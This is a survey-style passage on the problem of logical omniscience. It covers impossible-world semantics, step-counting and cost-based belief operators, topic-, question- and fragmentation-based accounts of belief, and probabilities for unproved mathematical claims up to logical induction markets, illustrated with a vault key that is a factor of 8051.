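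The same argument can be made about beliefs without mentioning worlds. An agent that believes every trivial consequence of what it believes also believes every consequence its rules can eventually yield. An agent that is not omniscient must therefore fail to believe something only one easy step from what it already believes. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, calls such a failure an epistemic oversight. Every limited agent must have some oversights, yet it seems irrational to have any particular one. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, find that attempts to relax the probability axioms run into similar trouble. Some replace omniscience with another idealisation, and others give up all logical competence.

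### Worlds that obey a weaker logic

One compromise is to let impossible worlds break the laws of classical logic but obey those of a weaker logic. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (Rasmussen 2015) describes a version that gives a sentence and its negation independent truth values, so that both can be true at one world and neither at another. An agent can then believe A and believe "if A then C" without believing C. But an agent who believes A and believes C must still believe "A and C", and one who believes not-not-A must believe A.

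The agent is now omniscient with respect to the weaker logic, so if it has a million separate beliefs, it also believes every conjunction of them. Mai (2023), in *Realizing impossibilities*, allows that this may be acceptable for a system whose knowledge consists of whatever follows from a database by the weaker logic, but not for people.

Weakening the logic also gives the wrong explanation for why an agent misses consequences of what it believes. Bjerring and Skipper give the example of a program that generates proofs in classical logic. It can use every classical rule and misses theorems only because its time and memory are limited. Similarly, the agent at the vault would readily infer the key from the factors if it had them, so blocking that inference does not explain why it lacks the key. Jago adds that the classically impossible worlds in such models make some sentence both true and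 false. A mathematician who wonders whether an unproved theorem is false isn't considering a world like that.

### Bjerring's impossibility result

In a letter to the philosopher Graham Priest, David Lewis wrote that he reasoned about "subtly impossible situations" and rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but did not understand how to tell the two apart. A natural hope is that a model could include the subtle ones and exclude the blatant ones. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves that this cannot work if worlds are complete. No set of worlds satisfies all three of these conditions:

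1. Some of the worlds are impossible.
2. Every world is complete: for each sentence A, it contains A or it contains not-A.
3. No world is blatantly impossible, meaning that one can derive a contradiction from its sentences in at most one step.

For example, extending a subtly inconsistent set of sentences to a complete world can make the inconsistency blatant. The four sentences A, B, "if A, then if B then C" and not-C are inconsistent, but showing this takes two steps, first inferring "if B then C" and then C. A complete world containing these sentences must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", then that sentence and B yield C in one step, contradicting not-C. If it contains the negation, then A and the third sentence yield "if B then C" in one step, contradicting the negation.

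The general proof uses a standard fact about propositional logic with "not" and "if … then" as its only connectives. A set of sentences is consistent if, for all sentences A and C, it contains A exactly when it does not contain not-A, and it contains "if A then C" exactly when it lacks A or contains C. To see this, we can treat the basic sentences in the set as true and all other basic sentences as false. We can then use the two requirements to show, working up from shorter sentences to longer ones, that every sentence in the set is true.

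A complete but inconsistent world must therefore break one of the requirements. If it breaks the first, it contains both A and not-A, because a complete world contains at least one of them. If it breaks only the second, there are two cases. It may contain A and "if A then C" but lack C. It then contains not-C, which contradicts the C that follows in one step by *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from A and "if A then C" to C. Or it may lack "if A then C" even though it lacks A or contains C. It then contains the negation of "if A then C", from which A and not-C follow in one step. If the world lacks A, it contains not-A, which contradicts A. If it contains C, that contradicts not-C. Every complete impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible.

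Bjerring counts deriving both A and not-C from a negated conditional as a single step, but allowing a few steps would not change the result. The proof covers propositional logic, and Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics. The same pattern appears in the vault example. Suppose a complete world contains "89 divides 8051". Because it is complete, it must also contain either "8051 = 89 × 90 + 41" or its negation, and either "a remainder of 41 means that 89 does not divide 8051" or its negation. If it contains both statements, it is one step from a contradiction. If it contains the negation of either, it contains the negation of something the agent could easily check.

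The most promising way out, as Bjerring says, is to drop completeness and allow partial worlds, such as the world i above, which contained only a few sentences and settled nothing about remainders. But the earlier argument about easy steps still applies. If partial worlds contain every trivial consequence of their sentences, the agent is again omniscient with respect to its rules, and if they don't, the agent lacks some trivial belief. We also need to decide how much a partial world may leave out, since one that contains "A and C" but not A seems too incomplete to describe anything a competent person would consider possible. Partial worlds are more plausible for subjects an agent has never thought about, though Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, treat subject matter separately by giving each sentence a topic.

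### Jago's indeterminate boundary

Jago accepts that limited agents have oversights but denies that we can ever correctly point to one. He compares this to guests taking sweets from a box at a party. A guest who takes three is not greedy and one who takes 1,000 is, but nobody can identify the exact number at which greed begins. Similarly, an agent's knowledge ends somewhere along a long proof, but there is no particular step at which it determinately ends.

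His formal model ranks worlds by how hard their contradictions are to find. A world consists of a set of sentences it makes true and a set it makes false, and some sentences may be in neither. Its rank is the size of the smallest proof that these assignments conflict, and a consistent world has infinite rank. Worlds ranked above some cutoff are candidates for an agent to leave open, but the cutoff is vague. For a given cutoff, C is a trivial consequence of some premises if no world above the cutoff makes the premises true and C false. Inferring A from "A and C" becomes trivial at a cutoff of 2, *modus ponens* at 3, and inferring not-A from "if A then C" and not-C at 5.

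A world above the cutoff can make the premises true while omitting C from both sets, and in that case the agent may fail to know C. Jago treats it as indeterminate which worlds the agent leaves open. Some ways of making this precise exclude the impossible worlds that do not make C true, and under those precise versions the agent knows C. Jago proves that if C is a trivial consequence of what an agent determinately knows, it is never determinate that the agent fails to know C.

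Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple artificial agent. It stores p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on, and it can apply *modus ponens* only once. The only trivial consequence it can draw is p₂. It must have an oversight, so we can say exactly what the oversight is: it does not believe p₂. Jago might reply that the agent does believe p₂ implicitly, since he counts someone as believing what they would sincerely agree to if asked. But that only moves the boundary to p₃, which is one step from p₂ but two steps from what the agent stores, so the agent could not agree to it. The boundary can be perfectly sharp for a machine whose rules and limits we know, so Jago's account is more plausible for people, whose limits we know only roughly.

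The indeterminacy also does not explain how the agent answers questions. When asked whether p₂ is true, it immediately outputs "yes" because it can infer p₂, and it could still infer p₂ if its beliefs were fully determinate.

### Counting the steps of reasoning

Bjerring and Skipper therefore separate what an agent believes from what it can come to believe. They add an operator ⟨n⟩, where ⟨n⟩BA means that the agent believes A after some chain of at most n inference steps. To evaluate it, we extend each open impossible world with sentences that follow from its contents within n steps, and leave possible worlds as they are. ⟨n⟩BA is true if we can do this so that A is true at every resulting world. If C follows from the agent's beliefs in n steps, then ⟨n⟩BC is true even when BC is not. Step counts add, so an agent that can reach A in one step and "if A then C" in two can reach C in four, counting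 one for *modus ponens*.

This avoids the earlier collapse because BA itself obeys no closure principle. A competent agent may lack an obvious belief but can form it as soon as it needs to. However, the extension of world i at the vault is odd because adding "the key is 83" does not remove "the key is 89". After the calculation, the agent therefore leaves open a world where both are true. It believes only the first, because the second is false at w1 and w2.

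Mai has the agent discard worlds instead. When it realises that A is true, it rules out the impossible worlds where A is not true, so realising that the key is 83 eliminates i. Mai also objects that Bjerring and Skipper's definitions are needlessly complicated, since they involve choosing one extension for each open world, and it is unclear that their choice function always yields a result when the sets of extensions overlap. But Mai's simpler operation does not measure effort. An agent can realise any truth of propositional logic in a single update, however long the proof is.

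Rasmussen assigns each inference rule a cost, which can represent the time it takes to apply. If an agent knows that A is not untrue, and that if A then C, it can come to know "A and C" by removing the double negation, applying *modus ponens* and joining the two results, at a total cost equal to the sum of the three. The logic can therefore distinguish agents that lack a rule from agents that have it but lack the resources to apply it often enough. It assumes that agents never forget and that the facts do not change while they reason. Rasmussen states the logic through axioms and leaves its interpretation in terms of worlds for later work. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) supplies two such interpretations. One of them uses impossible worlds and extends to the resources that reasoning consumes.

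Counting steps or costs still leaves out the search for the right steps. Both ⟨n⟩ and Rasmussen's operator concern whether some chain of inferences reaches the conclusion. Suppose the agent has a rule that lets it divide 8051 by any prime it likes. One chain begins by dividing by 83, which gives 97, so the key counts as only a few steps away. But an agent that tries primes in order needs 23 divisions to find it. The gap is far larger for a number several hundred digits long, where one division by the right prime would reveal the factors but nobody knows which prime to try. To predict when the agent will open the vault, we need its rules, their costs, and the order in which it applies the rules.

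## Belief limited by topic, question or compartment

One can keep Hintikka's possible worlds, without adding impossible ones, and require more for belief than truth in every world the agent has not ruled out. The further condition might be that the agent grasps what the claim is about, that the claim answers a question the agent has, or that the information is available for the task at hand. The vault example tests whether these proposals can describe an agent that has not done a calculation. The job applicant example is a different test, because someone can know that a 40 per cent chance of success is a 60 per cent chance of failure and still be more hopeful on hearing the first wording.

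### Topics

Someone who watches Mary eat an ice cream learns nothing about John's chips, because what they see is not about John. Franz Berto, Peter Hawke and Aybüke Özgün build this thought into the definition of belief. Rossi (2025), in *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents*, states the simplest version, which serves for knowledge as well. An agent believes A if and only if:

1. A is true in every world the agent has not ruled out, and
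2. the topic of A is part of the sum of all the topics the agent grasps.

In symbols, S ⊆ [A] and t(A) ⊑ τ, where t(A) is the topic of A, τ is everything the agent grasps and ⊑ means "is part of". The topic of a compound sentence is the fusion of the topics of its basic sentences. Words such as "not", "and", "or" and "if" add nothing to the topic, and order and repetition do not affect it. For example, "the vault is locked" and "the vault is not locked" have the same topic.

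Several closure principles still hold. If an agent believes "A and C", both halves are true in every open world and each half's topic is part of the whole's topic, so the agent believes each half. For similar reasons, an agent that believes A and believes C also believes "A and C", and one that believes A and "if A then C" also believes C. But an agent can believe A without believing "A or C", because C may involve a topic the agent doesn't grasp. In Rossi's example, someone who lacks the concept of being ectothermic, or cold-blooded, can know that the naked mole-rat is a mammal without knowing that it is a mammal or ectothermic. Closure under equivalence fails too, since A is equivalent to "A and (C or not-C)" whatever C is about. In general, an agent that believes A also believes those consequences of A whose topics are part of A's topic.

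This does not help in the vault case. The agent grasps the topic, because it understands what it would be for the key to be 83. "The key is 83" is also true in w1 and w2, the only worlds the agent has left open, so on this account it believes that the key is 83. An awareness set built from basic sentences has the same problem.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* uses topics to describe ignorance, with an example adapted from Stalnaker. William III, king of England in the 1690s, was not ignorant of whether England could avoid war with France. But he had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be odd to say that he was not ignorant of whether England could avoid a nuclear war with France. Yet "England can avoid war" is equivalent to "England can avoid war, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war". So a person can be ignorant of one of two equivalent claims and not of the other. Inferring this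 directly from the hyperintensionality of knowledge would require assuming that ignorance is simply the absence of knowledge. Someone who knows that 1 + 1 is not 3 does not know that 1 + 1 = 3, and several philosophers deny that this is a case of ignorance.

The paper provides sound and complete logics for three kinds of ignorance: ignorance of whether a claim is true, not knowing a truth, and believing that a truth is false. An agent is ignorant whether A if it does not grasp A's topic, or if A is true in some open worlds and false in others. William lacked the concept of nuclear war, so he was ignorant even of the logical truth that England either can or cannot avoid one. He might have accepted the sentence if shown it, but he could not have started reasoning about the matter himself. The agent at the vault grasps the topic, and its open worlds agree about the key, so by this definition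 it is not ignorant of the key. The logic therefore doesn't capture the ignorance of someone who has the relevant concepts but hasn't yet done the calculation.

In a co-written chapter of the thesis, Rossi and Sven Rosenkranz argue that topic models make some knowledge too easy to attain. A trefoil knot is a loop with three crossings, and every trefoil knot is chiral, meaning that it can't be turned or moved to match its mirror image. This is a necessary truth, but finding it out takes topology, expert testimony or demanding mental rotation. A topic model correctly allows an agent to know that a shape is a trefoil knot without knowing that it is chiral, since the agent may not grasp what chirality is. But suppose the agent knows only that the shape is a trefoil knot *or* chiral. Since trefoil knots are necessarily chiral, this disjunction is true in exactly the worlds where the shape is chiral,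 and its topic includes the topic of "the shape is chiral". The model therefore implies that the agent, who grasps the concept of chirality, knows the shape is chiral without needing a proof, even though the disjunction is a weaker claim than "the shape is a trefoil knot".

The topic theorists Hawke and colleagues answer a related problem about conjunctions by suggesting that people confuse knowing a conjunction with knowing each half of it, perhaps in different parts of the mind. Rossi and Rosenkranz point out that this cannot explain the knot example, because the agent there knows a disjunction and could draw the unwanted inference within any one part of the mind. Adding an impossible world where the shape is a trefoil knot but not chiral blocks the inference. But if the only reason for adding that world is that the agent seems not to know the shape is chiral, the model has been fitted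 to the answer it was supposed to give.

A topic model also has difficulty with the job applicant. If failing is just not succeeding, both wordings are about the chance of getting the job, because "not" adds nothing to a topic. The modeller could give failure a topic of its own, but then someone could hold one belief without the other only if they did not grasp one of the topics, and every applicant knows what failing is. Hawke and colleagues' version, in which each part of the mind has its own open worlds and its own topics, does better. The part that responds to the word "success" might not include the topic of failure. But then the division of the mind explains the difference in belief, and topics only help to describe it.

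### Questions

Seth Yalcin and others limit belief by the distinctions an agent draws. They represent a question as a partition of the possible worlds into non-overlapping groups, called cells, one for each complete answer. In the six worlds of the vault example, the key is 83 in w1 and w2, 89 in w3 and w4, and 97 in w5 and w6. The vault is locked in w1, w3 and w5.

| Question | Cells |
|---|---|
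| What is the key? | {w1, w2}, {w3, w4}, {w5, w6} |
| Is the key 83? | {w1, w2}, {w3, w4, w5, w6} |
| Is the key below 90? | {w1, w2, w3, w4}, {w5, w6} |
| Is the vault locked? | {w1, w3, w5}, {w2, w4, w6} |

Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, treats a belief as a question paired with an answer. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one. "Is the key below 90?" is part of "What is the key?" but not of "Is the key 83?", because answering "no" to the latter leaves open both 89 and 97. An agent who believes an answer to a question also believes whatever that answer implies about any part of the question. If the agent also believes an answer to one of the parts, it combines the two into a single answer to the larger question. An agent can therefore believe that the key is 83, in answer to "Is the key 83?", without believing that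 it is below 90.

Stalnaker considered a question-based account of belief in 1991 but put it aside. He could see how it would work for people who staff information booths, but not how it would explain rational action in general. Hoek answers that choices raise questions too. A choice raises a question if the value of each option depends only on the answer. For example, a guest choosing a wine to go with dinner faces the question "What's for dinner?" To believe an answer is to be disposed, in any choice that raises the question, to reject options that are worse if the answer is true. Deduction can then be useful even though it rules out no possible worlds, because it can let an agent answer a question that the agent could not answer before. Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein propose a question-sensitive theory of intention, and *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) also treats intention as hyperintensional.

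Hoek illustrates the account with a story about Juliet, who comes home to a note with a smudged phone number ending in 6300. She recognises it as Romeo's and goes to see him. Nobody answers the door, so she runs to a phone booth, dials 212-529 and finds that she can't remember the last four digits. Her visit is puzzling if she doesn't believe that Romeo's number ends in 6300, and her failure to finish dialling is puzzling if she does. On Hoek's account, she could answer the question she faced at home, "Whose number ends in 6300?", but not the one she faced in the booth, "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?"

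In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that Hoek's own rules undermine this explanation. In the booth, Juliet has to decide which number to dial, so her question is "What is Romeo's number?" She believes a partial answer to it, that the number begins with 212-529. "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is part of that question, and she believes the answer is yes. By the rule for combining answers, she must then believe that the number is 212-529-6300, so she should be able to dial it.

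The rule about parts also requires agents to believe too much. Kipper and colleagues imagine that Chip has memorised the security code on his debit card, which is 107. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so under the rule Chip must believe that it is prime. He must also believe that it is the 28th prime, and that it has every other mathematical property of 107. Questions limit which consequences an agent has to believe, but a question with many possible answers has many parts, so the agent still has to believe many consequences.

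The agent at the vault gets the key without having to factor 8051. "Is the key the smaller prime factor of 8051?" and "Is the key 83?" are the same question, because both divide the worlds into {w1, w2} and the rest. An agent that has accepted the operator's definition believes that the answer is yes. This question is part of a larger one, "What is the key?", which typing a number into the keypad raises. If the agent believes anything in answer to the larger question, even only that the key is 83, 89 or 97, then by the combining rule it believes that the key is 83.

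The rules are hard to change because Hoek derives both from the principle that links belief to action, so dropping them would mean giving up his answer to Stalnaker. Impossible worlds would separate the definition from "the key is 83", but they also include a world where the date is 5 July and the month is not July. As Kipper and colleagues observe, "What's the month?" would then no longer be part of "What's the date?", and Hoek's rules would have almost nothing left to apply to. In 2025, *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* gave a formal account in which a belief can rest on weak evidence and can even be a guess at the answer to a question. This relaxes how much evidence a belief requires, which is separate from how much an agent must infer from it.

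The two wordings of the applicant's chances also count as one belief. "What is the chance of success?" and "What is the chance of failure?" divide the worlds in the same way, since each chance fixes the other. For people, the wordings may well bring to mind different further questions, such as what the new office will be like or how to pay the rent. But this leaves the belief about the chances unchanged and doesn't explain why hearing about success should make success seem likelier. Kipper and colleagues cite framing effects as evidence that what someone does can depend on how a choice is presented, not only on which question it raises.

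### Compartments

A reverse phone book lists subscribers by number instead of by name. It contains the same information as an ordinary phone book, but it is far more useful to someone who has a number and wants a name. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, think that people's access to their memories often depends on the question in a similar way. For example, when Jack is asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H, but when he is asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce it. To predict what Jack will do, we need to know both what information he has and what he can use it for.

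Elga and Rayo record this in an access table, which lists the information available to an agent in each kind of situation. They develop an idea from David Lewis and Stalnaker, who explained some failures of reasoning by dividing a mind into several compartments. In a case modelled on one of Lewis's, Andy treats a London street as running east–west when he arrives on foot and north–south when he arrives by train. Each row of his table is consistent, so his contradictory beliefs do not commit him to believing everything. The table also distinguishes Andy from a traveller with the opposite habits, who has the same contradictory beliefs but gets lost in different situations.

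Here is a table for an agent that can multiply but has not factored 8051.

| Task | Information available |
|---|---|
| Check a note reading "8051 = 83 × 97" | The sentence on the note is true |
| Type the key into the keypad | The key is the smaller prime factor of 8051, but nothing about which numeral stands for that factor |

The agent recognises that the equation is correct when someone hands it the note, but has nothing to type when asked for the key. Elga and Rayo count information as available if the agent can deploy it immediately, so the agent need not have stored the product in advance. They borrow a comparison with a bookshop, whose customers care whether a book arrives promptly, not whether it was in stock or printed to order.

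The table works only if its information is about sentences. The equation 8051 = 83 × 97 is true in every possible world, so it would otherwise be available for every task, and the row for the keypad would include the key. That row must allow for worlds where the *sentence* "8051 = 83 × 97" is false because some of its symbols mean something else. The account therefore relies on Stalnaker's view that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about language.

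This approach does handle the job applicant. The table can have one row for hearing about a 40 per cent chance of success and another for hearing about a 60 per cent chance of failure. Both rows can include the fact that the wordings are equivalent, and the row for success can still give a higher probability to getting the job, because nothing requires different rows to agree. Someone who considers both wordings together is in a single situation and so has a single expectation, which suggests that the framing effect should then disappear. But the table doesn't explain the effect, because it could equally represent people becoming more hopeful on hearing about failure.

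How much a table can explain depends on how finely it divides situations. A table with a separate row for every number the agent might have to factor would be little more than a list of successes and failures. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to capture most of what an agent is rationally disposed to do, and coarse enough to describe it systematically. For an agent that tries only the first 20 primes, a row for numbers whose smallest prime factor is above 71 would cover 8051 and predict failure on many other numbers.

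Hoek objects that if beliefs affect action only under special conditions, we can no longer predict what people will do. When we see someone calmly sipping tea, we infer that they do not believe it is poisoned, and that inference would be worthless if people typically failed to act on their beliefs. Kipper and colleagues answer that a struck match lights only if there is oxygen, yet we still make useful predictions about matches. They would tie each belief to a set of normal circumstances, which could include how someone words a question or whether loud music is playing. The comparison with matches seems right, but chemists can explain why a match needs oxygen, whereas an access table is deliberately neutral about the mechanism that produces its rows.

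Because of this neutrality, an access table can describe both Jack and the agent at the vault, although their failures differ. Jack has learned his neighbour's name but cannot retrieve it, whereas the agent has never worked out the factors. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations of limited access, one that divides beliefs into compartments and one that appeals to how representations are processed. The vault is mainly a problem of processing.

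### Reasoning inside a compartment

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give each row a single coherent probability function, defined over sets of possible worlds, so within a row a proposition is never more probable than one it entails. They require coherence because without it an agent could think "it is sunny and windy" likelier than "it is sunny". Requiring coherence only for obvious steps would not help, because a chain of such steps would still commit the agent to remote consequences.

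Their solution is to spread the obvious steps over the whole table. A row has to include facts about how "and", "or" and "not" work only for the sentences the agent has in mind in that situation. For example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

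Watson at first thinks the sentence might be true. If he attends to the opening part, he sees that it amounts to S. The closing part amounts to W, and the middle part rules out having both. Each time he attends to a few of the pieces, he learns a fact about how they combine, and every row of his table takes that fact into account. Eventually he gives the whole sentence probability 0 and declines the bet. In this model, thinking is one of Watson's options, and he can weigh its expected benefit against the value of betting immediately.

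An agent can also believe something impossible, although no row can give an impossible claim a probability above 0. Gottlob Frege believed that every concept has an extension, the collection of things it applies to, until Bertrand Russell pointed out in a 1902 letter that this led to a contradiction. Elga and Rayo reply that belief is a feature of the whole table. On their view, an agent has a belief if it has enough of the dispositions that people ordinarily associate with that belief, whether or not any row gives the claim a high probability. So the careless agent at the vault could believe that 8051 is prime. But Elga and Rayo think the relation between beliefs and tables is too messy for any simple principle to capture, so the account no longer has a clause like Hintikka's that settles exactly what an agent believes.

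Even the restricted requirement can be too strong within a row. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player considers a card from a shuffled deck. The player correctly gives "the card is an ace" a probability of 4/52, "the card is a heart" 13/52, and both being true 1/52. The model then requires the player to give "the card is an ace or a heart" a probability of exactly 16/52. A sensible player might not have done this short calculation yet, and the model does not allow for that.

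The restriction helps with Soysal's objection that someone can write all the axioms and rules of arithmetic on one sheet of paper and still not see a proof. Frege had his own axioms in front of him for years. On Elga and Rayo's account, he lacked only the information that one of them implied a particular contradictory instance, and this became available to him once Russell's letter drew his attention to that instance. Similarly, a person looking at the sheet can accept a general rule without having the information that it covers a case they are not thinking about. But to represent this with possible worlds, we must leave open worlds where a word such as "every" has a non-standard meaning, so that the rule is true and the instance is false. This revives the objection that mathematical doubt does not seem to be doubt about meaning.

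## Probabilities for mathematical claims not yet proved

An agent that has divided 8051 by the first 20 primes and then run out of time knows that the key is 73, 79, 83 or 89. It doesn't know which, but it could reasonably bet as if the four were about equally likely. This is logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from known facts, which more thinking could remove without new observations. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, contrast it with ordinary uncertainty by imagining a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, and thinking won't tell us how the coin landed. Or we may know the input but not have worked out the result, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

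Mathematicians often judge how likely a claim is to be true before anyone has proved it. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, mentions the rule of thumb that a large number N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, before one has tried any divisors. For 8051 that is about one in nine. In a comment on the post, David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan as saying that experts disagreed about whether the Poincaré conjecture was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. The evidence for the broader conjecture did not bear directly on Poincaré's, but it convinced most experts that both were true.

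### Why coherent probabilities leave no room for doubt

Elga and Rayo required coherent probabilities within each row of an access table. In Yuan's formulation, probabilities for sentences are coherent if they meet three conditions:

1. A logical truth has probability 1.
2. Equivalent sentences have the same probability.
3. For any A and C, Pr(A) = Pr(A and C) + Pr(A and not-C).

As with weights spread over possible worlds, a sentence is never more probable than one it entails. Let C be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If C is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so given those axioms "1 + 1 = 2" entails it. A coherent agent must therefore be at least as sure of C as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If C is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and C gets probability 0. Either way, the agent cannot give C the 10 per cent that seems sensible to anyone who has not calculated the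 digit.

Coherent agents can still be uncertain about some mathematics. A model of a set of axioms is a structure in which all the axioms are true. Coherent probabilities correspond to ways of distributing a total weight of 1 over the models, according to a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes are true in some of its models and false in others, but every digit of π is the same in all of them. Coherent probabilities can therefore represent doubt about which model is right, but not about how a calculation will turn out.

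Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended coherence by pointing out that a bookmaker can offer an incoherent agent a "Dutch book", a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together lose it money whatever happens. As Garrabrant and colleagues report, Ellery Eells objected that the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the agent does not. Someone who has factored 8051 can offer the agent at the vault a ticket for 25 cents that pays $1 if the smaller prime factor is 89. The agent thinks the price is fair, but the ticket cannot win. By this standard, the agent is irrational merely because it has not finished factoring 8051.

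The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested requiring Pr(A) ≤ Pr(C) only once the agent has established that A entails C. His rule allows doubt about the digit of π, but it places hardly any limit on what the agent may believe before then, so the agent at the vault could be 97 per cent sure of 89 for no reason.

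In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed treating "A entails C" as a further claim that an agent can doubt and later learn. He wanted to explain how a theory can gain support from facts that scientists already knew. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, and the discovery that general relativity implies this shift counted strongly in favour of general relativity. But conditioning on a fact that already has probability 1 leaves every probability unchanged. On Garber's account, confidence in the theory rises because scientists learn that it entails the fact.

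Corfield works through a small mathematical example in the comments on Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 per cent sure it is right. A friend points out that if the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this test. Suppose the chance that the formula is wrong but passes anyway was 10 per cent. The probability of passing was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and confidence in the formula should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. A coherent agent could never make this update, because the result at height zero follows from algebra, and the agent would have given passing the test a probability of 0 or 1 from the start.

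### Probabilities that no program can compute

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no machine, however much time it had, could reach the coherence that one might keep as an ideal for real agents to approximate. They begin with two requirements that Hilary Putnam placed on a logic of scientific reasoning. The logic's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it must at least include arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, which ideally means computable.

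A framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982 gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including those that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Suppose that a formula of arithmetic defined these probabilities, using code numbers to refer to sentences. A false sentence has a true negation, so it would get probability 0, and a sentence would be true exactly when its probability was 1. We could therefore construct a formula that holds of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists, since we could use it to build a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Arithmetic therefore cannot define these probabilities, and since it can define every computable function, no program can compute them.

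A natural fallback is to require certainty only about what PA proves, not about every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues call a probability function deductively closed if it gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA, and if Pr(A or C) = Pr(A) + Pr(C) whenever PA proves that A and C are not both true. This helps only if we also drop the Gaifman condition, under which the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to n has it. The condition holds automatically if every individual in every model has a name, but adding it to deductive closure gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. PA proves every true sentence that a finite search can confirm, so those sentences have probability 1. Negation turns probability 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Now suppose probability matches truth for every instance of "some number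 has F". If the claim is true, one instance has probability 1, and so does the claim. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, so the limit is 0 and the claim has probability 0 too. Repeating this for sentences with more and more quantifiers shows that probability matches truth for every sentence of arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

Without the Gaifman condition, some deductively closed probability functions are definable in arithmetic. We start with the theorems of PA and go through a list of all sentences, accepting each one unless those already accepted refute it, in which case we accept its negation. The result is a consistent set that contains every sentence or its negation. We give its members probability 1 and all other sentences 0. A weighted average of several such functions gives intermediate probabilities that change when we learn something. A program cannot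 follow this procedure directly, because it would need to determine that no refutation of a sentence exists. But it can assume that there is none and revise its choices whenever it finds one. Its answer for any given sentence eventually stops changing, so it computes these probabilities in the limit. However, we cannot tell at any stage how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

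No program can calculate the values of a deductively closed function to any precision we like. Suppose one could. It could then take the first sentence on our list, A₁, and calculate the probabilities of A₁ and not-A₁ more and more precisely until one of them is clearly above 0. This must happen, because they add up to 1. Say it is A₁. The program then does the same with "A₁ and A₂" and "A₁ and not-A₂", whose probabilities add up to that of A₁, and continues down the list. Each finite set of choices has positive probability, so PA does not refute it, since anything PA refutes has probability 0. The program would thus generate a consistent extension of PA that settles every sentence, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do that. Nor can a program approximate the probabilities only from below. Since Pr(A) = 1 − Pr(not-A), a lower bound on Pr(not-A) gives an upper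 bound on Pr(A), and the lower and upper bounds together would make the function computable.

This result concerns a single, finished assignment of probabilities. Mercier and colleagues suggest using impossible worlds and requiring only that an agent be certain of C once it has learned both A and that A implies C. Another possibility is a program that produces new probabilities every day. No day's probabilities would be deductively closed, but they could improve as the program received more theorems.

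### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 25 cents represents a probability of 25 per cent. Each day the reasoner sets prices and has to buy and sell at them. Meanwhile a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The aim is for prices to become accurate well before the theorem-prover finds the proofs.

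A trader is a method that turns the history of prices, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. An efficient trader must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold.

On any given day the theorem-prover has not yet settled most sentences, so we value a trader's holdings separately in every world that is still open. A world here assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, in keeping with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and makes every sentence proved so far true. Some of these are in effect impossible worlds. For example, "89 divides 8051" is false, but it is true in some open worlds until the theorem-prover has proved enough arithmetic to refute it. The modeller does not have to choose which impossible worlds to include, because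 the theorem-prover gradually rules them out.

A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds open on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but rises without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that satisfies it. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader that bought one share a day would risk 50 cents a day until the theorem-prover listed the sentence, and then gain 50 cents a day without risk, so the criterion rules out such prices. But it permits the Dutch book against the agent at the vault, because a bookmaker who sells the agent one worthless ticket makes only 25 cents.

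A trader can also profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem-prover has proved that the smaller prime factor of 8051 is one of four numbers, and the prices are as follows.

| Smaller prime factor of 8051 | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| 73 | 15 cents |
| 79 | 20 cents |
| 83 | 20 cents |
| 89 | 25 cents |
| Total | 80 cents |

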